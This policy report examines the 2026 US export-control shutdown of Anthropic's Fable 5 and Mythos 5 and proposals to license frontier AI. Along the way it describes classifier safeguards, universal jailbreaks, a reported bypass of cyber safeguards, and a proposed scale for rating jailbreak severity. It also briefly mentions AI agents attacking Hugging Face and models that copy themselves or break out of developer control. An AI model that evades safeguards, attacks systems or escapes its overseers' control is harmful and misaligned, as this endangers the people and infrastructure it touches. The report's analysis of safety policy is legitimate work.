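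Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected to that last term, arguing that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks, as Quartz (2026) reported in May. A hospital that runs a partner's software would want such a warning, but it has no say in the partner's contract with Anthropic.

Some outsiders thought the restriction was justified, including the software developer Simon Willison, who wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026), on the day of the announcement, that it "sounds necessary to me". It also had a precedent in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it was worried about disinformation, as the British defence think tank RUSI recalls in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

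### Finding flaws faster than people could fix them

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

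Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its figures for the more serious flaws fall steeply at each stage.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
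| Patched | 75 |

The model correctly identified a flaw in 91% of the assessed cases but correctly rated its severity in only 62%. Maintainers had patched just 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that most were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before it becomes public, and that it had probably missed some patches. It also acknowledged a shortage of people. Several maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to slow down.

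The security technologist Bruce Schneier was more suspicious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he called the low number of patches "weird", objected that Anthropic would not release the details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic could reasonably withhold details of unpatched flaws, but it was also slow to publish what it could. Garrity (2026), who tracks vulnerabilities for a security firm, found that Anthropic went more than three months after 22 May without updating its public ledger of disclosures.

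Mozilla's result is good evidence that early access can help a company with the staff to fix its own code. It helps volunteer projects less, because a few weeks is enough time to find the flaws but not to repair them. A developer that wants to restrict a model until defenders are ready may have to restrict it for much longer than finding the flaws takes.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. They cost the same, and Anthropic kept the data from both for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse.

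The main difference was in the classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for danger. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. They also flagged suspected attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. This fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, although Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests. Mythos 5 had no such restriction for cybersecurity, and Anthropic planned a separate programme to lift the biology and chemistry restrictions for a small number of researchers.

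Anthropic was therefore relying on its classifiers to give the public most of the model's abilities without the most dangerous ones. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. But the UK institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic said at launch that preventing all universal jailbreaks was probably impossible.

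### What the letter of 12 June required

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter did not explain the decision, but both sides later said officials were worried about people getting around Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse.

*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main requirement. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" to export or transfer either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply.

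In export law, a foreign person is someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation incorporated abroad. The order therefore covered a German engineer in California, even one employed by Anthropic. It did not cover an American using Fable in the United States, but an American using it in Paris might have needed a licence, because the order also applied to foreign destinations.

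Anthropic cut off all customers, although the government had not ordered it to. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the order applied immediately and the company had no reliable way of checking a user's nationality in real time.

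Checking customers' passports would not have been enough, because many businesses connect a model to their own software, and a foreign employee could be using Fable that way without logging in to it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig raised this problem in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and advised companies to look for such hidden connections.

### How the models came back

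Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and daily talks followed. The controls came off in two steps.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Controls begin; Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 26 June | More than 100 approved US institutions may use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

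The controls lasted 18 days. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list of 26 June included large companies and government agencies. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

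His final letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic, quoted in a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. The company agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. As quoted, these terms include no tests or deadlines. They also cover future models, which makes them much broader than the dispute over Fable.

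Anthropic said it would give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also said it would notify officials of significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

Some of this extended nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so the company might have agreed to it without pressure. But it made these promises while the government could keep the company's best products off the market. Executive Order 14409 describes much the same early access as voluntary.

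The government kept some influence over who could use Mythos after the export controls were withdrawn. On 30 June Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials to restore access for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

### The cost of the shutdown

Customers had no warning, and businesses that had built Fable into their products had to switch to another model or wait. Anthropic said Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people. The company's other models stayed online, which limited the damage, but a business that changes models may have to repeat its tests and check whether it can still keep its promises to customers. Greenberg Traurig expected lasting costs because companies would have to prepare for controls on other frontier models.

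The interruption came weeks after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Any lost sales are hard to estimate, since Fable had been available for only three days.

Foreign governments lost confidence that their access would continue. European officials and other allies told Semafor they were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington. RUSI argued that the episode strengthened the case for developing national models or relying on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. European governments were already pursuing such plans, so the shutdown was at most one cause, but it gave allies a concrete reason to worry about relying on American suppliers for software in systems such as power grids.

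The harm to cyber defenders is harder to determine. Axios reported that the shutdown had hurt allies' cyber capabilities, but Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. If that included Mythos Preview, partners that had not yet moved to Mythos 5 may have kept a tool nearly as good. American institutions on the approved list waited two weeks for access, and foreign partners waited longer.

### The security gain

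The clearest improvement was a new classifier. By Anthropic's figures, it blocked the reported way around the safeguards in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic said government testers had examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

It is less clear that the shutdown prevented any harm. Amazon researchers had discovered the problem, and Anthropic tested their findings on eight other models. All eight could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in the researchers' report, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which a US order to Anthropic could not restrict. If Anthropic's result is right, removing Fable for 18 days denied attackers very little.

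David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave a different account, which Rozenshtein summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said the problem was grave and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

The two accounts are difficult to reconcile, and the government has not published its tests. Anthropic's account has more technical detail, but the company has a great deal of money at stake. On the public evidence, the gain from the shutdown was modest, and better communication might have achieved most of it.

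One other benefit could last. The dispute showed that companies and officials had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would consider:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what people can do with existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack;
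- how easily someone could learn about it.

On such a scale, a method that gave users only what they could already get from older models would score low on the first test, even if it looked alarming. That test would have addressed the main point of disagreement in June.

### Export control as a licensing system

Export controls usually apply to goods, software and technical information. The Commerce Department can require exporters to get a licence before sending an item abroad. When the controls apply to an AI model, the licence depends on both the model and the customer.

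The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence from then on. It has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), applying one to every foreign national worldwide was unprecedented. It was also the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

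The legal basis was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two authorities in the letter. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a specific group of countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to people from all countries. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

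Even if these authorities covered the models, it is doubtful that using one over the internet counts as exporting it. The model's weights stay on servers in the United States, and the user receives only answers. Under a "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as sending it to that person's home country. But the department said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not enough. The rule also does not cover software in the form that computers run, as opposed to the source code that programmers write.

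The government's best reply is that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review counters that people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from running software, yet the rule still doesn't cover such software.

Rozenshtein suggested another legal basis, which is that some answers could count as controlled technology if they contained the information needed to build attack tools. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all questions from foreigners, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards did not work. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

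Export controls also lack a published standard for how capable a model must be, or how weak its safeguards, before it needs a licence. The Biden administration had put the weights of some models on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. Another developer could not tell from Anthropic's case whether its own model would need a licence.

The public got no notice either. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the 2018 Act's process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. They also asked what evidence it had, whether other models had the same capability, and who could decide to restore access. Two of them, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sponsored the FRONTIER Act a month later.

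Court review is also unusually narrow. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law normally used to challenge a federal agency. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but has much less room to argue that they weighed the evidence badly. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that access to a model was not an export. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left little for the court to decide.

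### Speed and its price

The department defended its actions mainly by pointing to their speed. Its spokesman, Benno Kass, told Semafor that officials had worked for "just two weeks" to protect security while keeping America ahead in AI. An ordinary rule would have taken far longer, because the department would normally publish a proposal and invite comments. If a widely available model could help attackers break into important systems, waiting months would be reckless, and attackers could learn from a public warning where to look.

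Officials may also have had few alternatives. Congress had not given any agency a general power to suspend a dangerous model, and Just Security noted that without broader safety rules, the department might have to keep using private orders. The talks did move quickly, and Anthropic had both models cleared by day 18, while a decision under the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure could take a month.

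But that comparison favours the government only on speed. Under the same bill, officials could still act immediately, but they would have to state the conditions for lifting an order when they issue it. Even in an emergency, Lutnick could have given Anthropic his reasons in the letter, in confidence if necessary.

The lack of stated reasons mattered more because of the company's history with the administration. Fortune (2026) noted that the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after contract talks broke down. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later celebrated the export controls. Officials may have acted only on the technical evidence, but they left people no way to check.

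OpenAI's Sam Altman supported extensive safety testing but said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". His company had a stake in the question because GPT-5.6 was still in its limited preview.

Anthropic accepted in principle that government could block AI releases. On 10 June, two days before the letter, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted officials to be able to block or reverse unsafe releases, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the shutdown, the company repeated that this power should come from a law with a fair and transparent process.

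Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, doubts that a law built to control things can govern capabilities that people access online. He argues that regulating access makes AI companies monitor customers and judge their intentions, even though the companies' commercial interests may differ from the public's. Under the June order, Anthropic had to do a crude form of this screening by sorting its users by nationality, which it could not do.

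### Anthropic's release pause in November

On 6 October, Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members into a larger Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Security teams can apply for the tier that suits their work, and approved users have fewer requests blocked.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay published on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. According to the passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company's classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. He also announced that the company would delay its next model by at least six weeks, and possibly longer if its safety and security work was not satisfactory by January.

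The pause applies to new models, so it did not remove customers' access to existing ones. Anthropic had already put a later version, Fable 5.2, on sale to subscribers and developers. Holding back an unreleased model is much less disruptive than withdrawing one that people depend on, and the company can do it without asking customers their nationality.

But Anthropic wrote the standard, decides when it has met that standard and can end the pause at any time. It has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to that of employees. This could help them find weaknesses in the safeguards, but the evaluators have no legal power to keep a model off the market. Competitors have no duty to wait, and Amodei indicated that Anthropic would not pause indefinitely while they moved ahead. He suggested that Congress could let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre,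 decide when a pause in training is warranted.

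## The MONITOR Act and other proposals for approval before release

On 3 December 2026, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced AI model. The White House's review is voluntary, so a company can still legally launch a model that officials dislike.

Schiff introduced the bill a month before this Congress ends, so he will probably have to reintroduce it in January. Democrats will then control Congress, and Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), a reprinted Associated Press story, reports that they want action on AI. President Trump could veto a licensing law, and in his June order he disclaimed any intention of creating one.

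### What the MONITOR Act would change

In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff's office promised "commonsense regulations" for the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the bill a "full-on licensing regime". A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. The bill relies on private assessors called independent verification organisations (IVOs), which also appear in the FRONTIER Act, rather than on officials to test models.

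After the assessment, a developer under the original FRONTIER Act could release a model over an IVO's objections unless the government issued an emergency order, whereas under the MONITOR Act the developer would have to wait for approval. When an agency must approve every model, a staff shortage stops all releases, while a shortage at an agency that can only block releases lets models out unexamined.

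Schiff had argued for binding rules since at least September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) recalled that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and called the result a failure. He thought one of the best ideas at the time was to place independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. Some companies were already asking for regulation, but he wanted a law that would apply to all AI companies.

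Hashim and colleagues suggest that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The comparison is fair on timing, but a statute would also give developers a formal decision they could challenge.

### What a licensing law has to settle

How hard a licence is to get depends mostly on the details of the law. American drug law is a useful comparison because Congress and the courts have had decades to work them out. The table matches the main provisions of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act with the choices that any AI licensing law has to make.

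| Issue | US law on new drugs | The choice for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The company that wants to sell the drug | Only the original developer, or also a firm that modifies the model |
| Evidence | Well-controlled trials showing that the drug works, and adequate safety tests | Tests of dangerous abilities, of safeguards, or of both |
| Decision | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A government agency, with or without private assessors |
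| Deadline | 180 days in the statute; for most new active ingredients, the FDA aims for ten months after a 60-day initial check | Days, weeks or months, and what happens if the regulator misses the date |
| Grounds for refusal | A list in the statute, including inadequate tests and poor manufacturing | A fixed limit on risk, or a comparison of risks and benefits |
| Conditions | Warnings, limits on who may dispense the drug, further studies | Vetted users, monitoring, limits on the tools a model can use |
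| Appeal | A hearing at the FDA, then a federal appeals court | Whether the model stays off the market during the appeal |
| Penalties | Criminal penalties, seizure and court injunctions | Fines large enough to matter to a company worth over a trillion dollars |

The grounds for refusal probably matter most. Suppose testers find that a model can break into poorly defended networks, but its safeguards stop nearly every attempt to make it do so. A law that limited capability would keep the model off the market, while one that limited the remaining risk might allow it, perhaps with conditions, but the developer would have to prove that its safeguards work.

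### The SAFE AI draft

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations (SAFE) AI Act in November and a discussion draft in early December. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three main House and Senate proposals, ahead of the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, although only the MONITOR Act includes a licence.

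Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, whether publicly or internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

A developer may test and use a model internally for months before releasing it. If a developer finished a model on 1 March, started using it for its own research the next day and planned to sell it in June, it would not need a licence for release until June. By then, the model might have had access to the company's code and computers for three months. Under SAFE AI, the evaluators would have to see the model before 2 March. Some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing, so approval required only for public release would have come too late to prevent them.

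The draft would also let CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. The centre could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban AI research and development that runs without people. A licence for finished models could not easily do this, because the research would already be over when the developer applied.

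Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems, the victim could presumably sue without showing that anyone had told the agent to do it. Developers would remain liable after a model passed the government's tests, which would give them a reason to look for problems the evaluators missed. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

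The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the rest would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, companies would have until September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it would increase about elevenfold over that period. But the government would have to hire evaluators and write standards before it could enforce them, and a shorter deadline might lead to bad standards.

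### Other proposals for permission or a power to stop

An earlier Senate bill would have developed tests before any decision on licensing. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a Department of Energy programme to evaluate systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part before anyone could use their systems in interstate or foreign commerce, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) puts the minimum fine for non-compliance at $1 million a day.

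A requirement to take part in testing is easier to meet than a requirement to pass. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) describes the programme's purpose as giving Congress data for later decisions. The department would then have to produce a plan for permanent oversight, based on what it had learned about models' potential as weapons, their ability to copy themselves and their tendency to scheme. Under the bill, the plan would recommend standards, certification and "licensing requirements". This order is sensible, though it would have been more attractive in 2023, when there was more time to collect the data. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

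The Ban Superintelligence Act would require permission at a much earlier stage than the MONITOR Act would. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a new Department of Artificial Intelligence that would decide which laboratories could work on "advanced" AI. Its secretary would define that term, could change the threshold as technology improved, and would have complete access to the companies' digital and physical infrastructure. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez back the bill, but it was unclear in November whether more moderate Democrats would.

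Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that came closer to a blocking power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report of 14 September that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government stop unsafe models. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, which courts usually enforce after someone has been hurt. The draft would also override state AI laws, whereas the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft would leave stronger state laws in place. By 9 October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, thought that a bill John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were reportedly discussing was far from a deal. This appears to be the same draft.

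In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the sponsors cited the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

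Some Republicans who might resist licensing support a kill switch. Hashim and Irwin report that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, favours one for models that "go rogue". A kill switch would also be useful under a licensing system, since withdrawing approval does little if a model is already running on thousands of machines and its developer can't stop it quickly. But it would not stop downloaded open-weight models, or a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

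*Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by a committee of Britain's House of Commons, also dealt with evidence before release and a power to stop a model.

### How regulators license drugs, aircraft and reactors

Supporters of AI licensing often point to other dangerous technologies that governments license. The American systems for drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors all require evidence of safety in advance, but their regulators check different things and intervene at different stages.

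| Regulator | What it checks | When the company needs permission | What happens after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Whether a drug is safe and effective for a stated use, and whether the factory can make it consistently | Before trials on people, and again before sale | Important changes to the drug, its label or its manufacture need further approval |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Whether a design meets airworthiness standards, whether the factory can reproduce it, and whether each aircraft is fit to fly | At each of those three steps | A major design change needs a new or amended certificate |
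| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The site, the reactor design, the operator and the emergency plans | Before construction and before operation, sometimes through one combined licence | The operator applies to amend a licence that can initially last 40 years |

The stage at which regulators require approval depends on when the technology becomes dangerous. A new drug can harm the first volunteer who takes it, so a company must tell the FDA its plans and wait 30 days before starting a trial. During that time, the agency can stop the trial. A reactor can release radiation before it sells any electricity, so its operator needs permission well before then. An AI model whose main danger is that it helps users do harm is more like a drug that is unsafe to sell, and a licence for release would suit it well. A model that might break out of its developer's systems is closer to a reactor, which is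 an argument for SAFE AI's earlier checks.

All three regulators also depend on the applicant for most of the evidence. The FDA does not run a company's clinical trials, and the FAA cannot redo every engineering test. Relying on applicants' evidence is therefore not unusual in licensing. But the older regulators know from experience which tests to ask for, and have enough in-house knowledge to notice when a test is poor.

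### Tests that cannot yet settle the question

The FAA expects a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen only about once in a billion flight hours. Testing a prototype for that long is impractical, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail, work out which combinations of failures would bring the aircraft down, and estimate the overall rate from there. This method cannot be used for a large AI model because it has no parts with known failure rates.

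Drug trials use statistics instead. If a side effect affects each patient with probability *p*, the chance that none of the *n* patients in a trial gets it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So if 3,000 people take a drug and none has a stroke because of it, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000.

Someone could do the same calculation for a model. If 3,000 attempts to get help with a cyberattack all fail, the success rate for such attempts is probably below one in 1,000. But a popular model might get a million such requests, and up to 1,000 of them could succeed. A more serious problem is that attackers don't choose their requests at random. They look for the one approach that works and then share it, so a low average rate is much less reassuring than it would be for a drug.

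Showing that a model has a dangerous ability is easier than showing that it lacks one. One working attack proves that the model can write attacks, while a failure may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way or gave it too little time. A regulator could therefore refuse a model with some confidence when tests reveal a dangerous ability, but would often have to base approval on tests that failed to find one.

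The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The institute describes such requirements as a sequence with unstated prerequisites. A licence has unstated prerequisites too. If Congress orders an agency to approve only safe models, the order will mean little until the agency decides what to measure.

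This weakens the case for a general licence more than the case for a narrow one. Testers already have demanding tests of offensive cyber capabilities, such as simulated attacks on a network, and a regulator could start with those. The evidence on loss of control is much less settled.

### Updates and general use

A drug remains the same chemical for as long as it is sold, but a developer may change an AI model several times a year. The developer may also give an unchanged model new tools, such as access to a computer, that let it do things it could not do during testing. Requiring approval for every change would overwhelm the regulator with applications, while requiring it for none would let the approval of a weak first version cover a much stronger successor.

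The EU's compute-based rule for modified models would be little help here. The FDA's approach to medical devices that contain AI may be a better example. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer doesn't have to apply again for changes that stay within it. An AI developer might similarly agree to repeat a set of cyber tests after each update and apply again only if the score rose above a certain level, though this would still depend on having good tests.

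The other difference is that the FDA approves a drug for a particular use. Doctors may prescribe it for something else, but they have training and professional duties, and patients usually need a prescription. A general-purpose model can help a child do homework, a company keep its accounts and an attacker break into a computer network. The regulator cannot weigh the benefits and risks of each use separately, and most people use the model without a professional's oversight.

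Conditional approval could help. A regulator might require strict cyber safeguards for general sale but let security teams use the model without them, much as Anthropic divided its model into Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The licence would then depend on the developer's checks on its users, so the regulator would have to inspect those checks too.

### Constitutional limits on licensing models

Congress clearly has the power to regulate products sold across state lines. The harder constitutional question is whether publishing an AI model is speech. If it is, requiring approval before release would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to almost any other restriction on speech.

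Lower courts have treated source code as speech in some cases. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they reached a decision. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It reasoned that the law was aimed at what the program did, not at any idea it expressed.

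A model's weights seem closer to the DVD program. Nobody reads their billions of numbers to learn an opinion, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks cares about what they do when a computer runs them. A chatbot's answers look much more like speech, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, early in the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was protected. The Supreme Court did not decide either question in the cases discussed here, so a licensing law would face uncertainty.

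An approval requirement's chances in court would depend heavily on the grounds for refusal. A rule against models that can write working attacks on power grids concerns what a model can do, so a court would probably ask whether the rule was reasonably tailored to an important public interest. Courts would probably strike down a rule against models that spread "misinformation", because it would concern ideas. China's tests for forbidden political content would have almost no chance of surviving in US courts.

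In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly and then either approve the film or go to court, where a judge had to rule promptly. If a court applied that rule to AI models, a regulator could not leave an application undecided, and the government would have to go to court itself to justify each refusal. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a judge blocked a magazine article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. An AI regulator could have the same difficulty restricting model weights that are already online.

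Other parts of the bills raise smaller questions. The MONITOR Act's use of private assessors should be fairly safe from constitutional challenge if the Commerce Department makes the final decision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a private body's role in running a federal programme because the agency remained in charge. SAFE AI's use of evaluators who work permanently inside a company raises a question about searches. The Supreme Court lets officials inspect some closely regulated businesses without a warrant, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it counted only four such industries, including mining and firearms dealing. SAFE AI's drafters would be wise to specify what the evaluators may look at and how a company can object.

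### The objection from delay

Critics of licensing worry that it would slow useful technology. The FDA usually aims to decide on a new drug about a year after submission. If an AI model were held back that long, the compute its foreign rivals use for training would grow fivefold in the meantime, at the rate Epoch AI reports. Delay can also harm security by keeping new tools from cyber defenders.

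Supporters reply that developers should already have done most of the work. In a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Maloy argued that companies ought to be able to show they have "done their homework" before wide use. Reviews of models have also been much quicker than reviews of drugs. OpenAI waited 13 days between its limited preview of GPT-5.6 and the public launch, and filings in Beijing took two months on average. Neither review applied a full legal standard of evidence, so a real licence would probably take longer than the American review.

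Some supporters see a slower pace as a benefit, and the SAFE AI draft would allow the government to require it. Supporters and opponents disagree about how dangerous the next models will be, and improving the paperwork will not resolve that.

A statutory deadline would help with ordinary bureaucratic delay, but lawmakers would have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. If the model is then approved automatically, a developer can benefit from submitting a huge, confusing application. If missing the deadline only embarrasses the regulator, the deadline may have little effect. One compromise would be to approve models automatically only if they score well below the danger level on a standard test.

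### The objection from capture by large firms

Licensing can protect the companies that already have a licence. A $20 million application is a minor expense for a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI, but 10% of the budget of one that spends $200 million. Large developers also have the staff to help write the tests, and they may prefer tests that suit their own methods.

There is already some evidence that big AI companies want to shape the law. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. Hashim's complaint is that a big company asked for light rules. Critics of licensing usually fear a different kind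 of capture, in which big companies ask for heavy rules to keep out competitors.

Supporters of binding rules respond that the government should write the standards. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute asked for mandatory standards set by government, "not AI companies", and compulsory audits by independent assessors. Exempting small developers would reduce the burden on competitors, but the exemption would have to exclude any small firm with a dangerous model.

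Even with official standards, a regulator can come to depend heavily on the company it oversees, as happened in aviation. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators traced both crashes partly to flight-control software whose dangers the FAA had not fully understood. Congress tightened the system in 2020. The MONITOR Act would use separate organisations instead of the developer's own staff, which is better, but they could still become too close to a handful of very rich clients. SAFE AI's government evaluators would avoid that financial tie, but they might still hope for a job at the company they inspect, which would probably pay more than the government.

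### The objection from political misuse

All three main bills would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the President can dismiss at will. Conner's worry that officials could favour one company over its rivals would therefore apply to licences too. An administration could also threaten to refuse a licence to influence how a chatbot answers political questions, and the developer might give in without outsiders learning of it.

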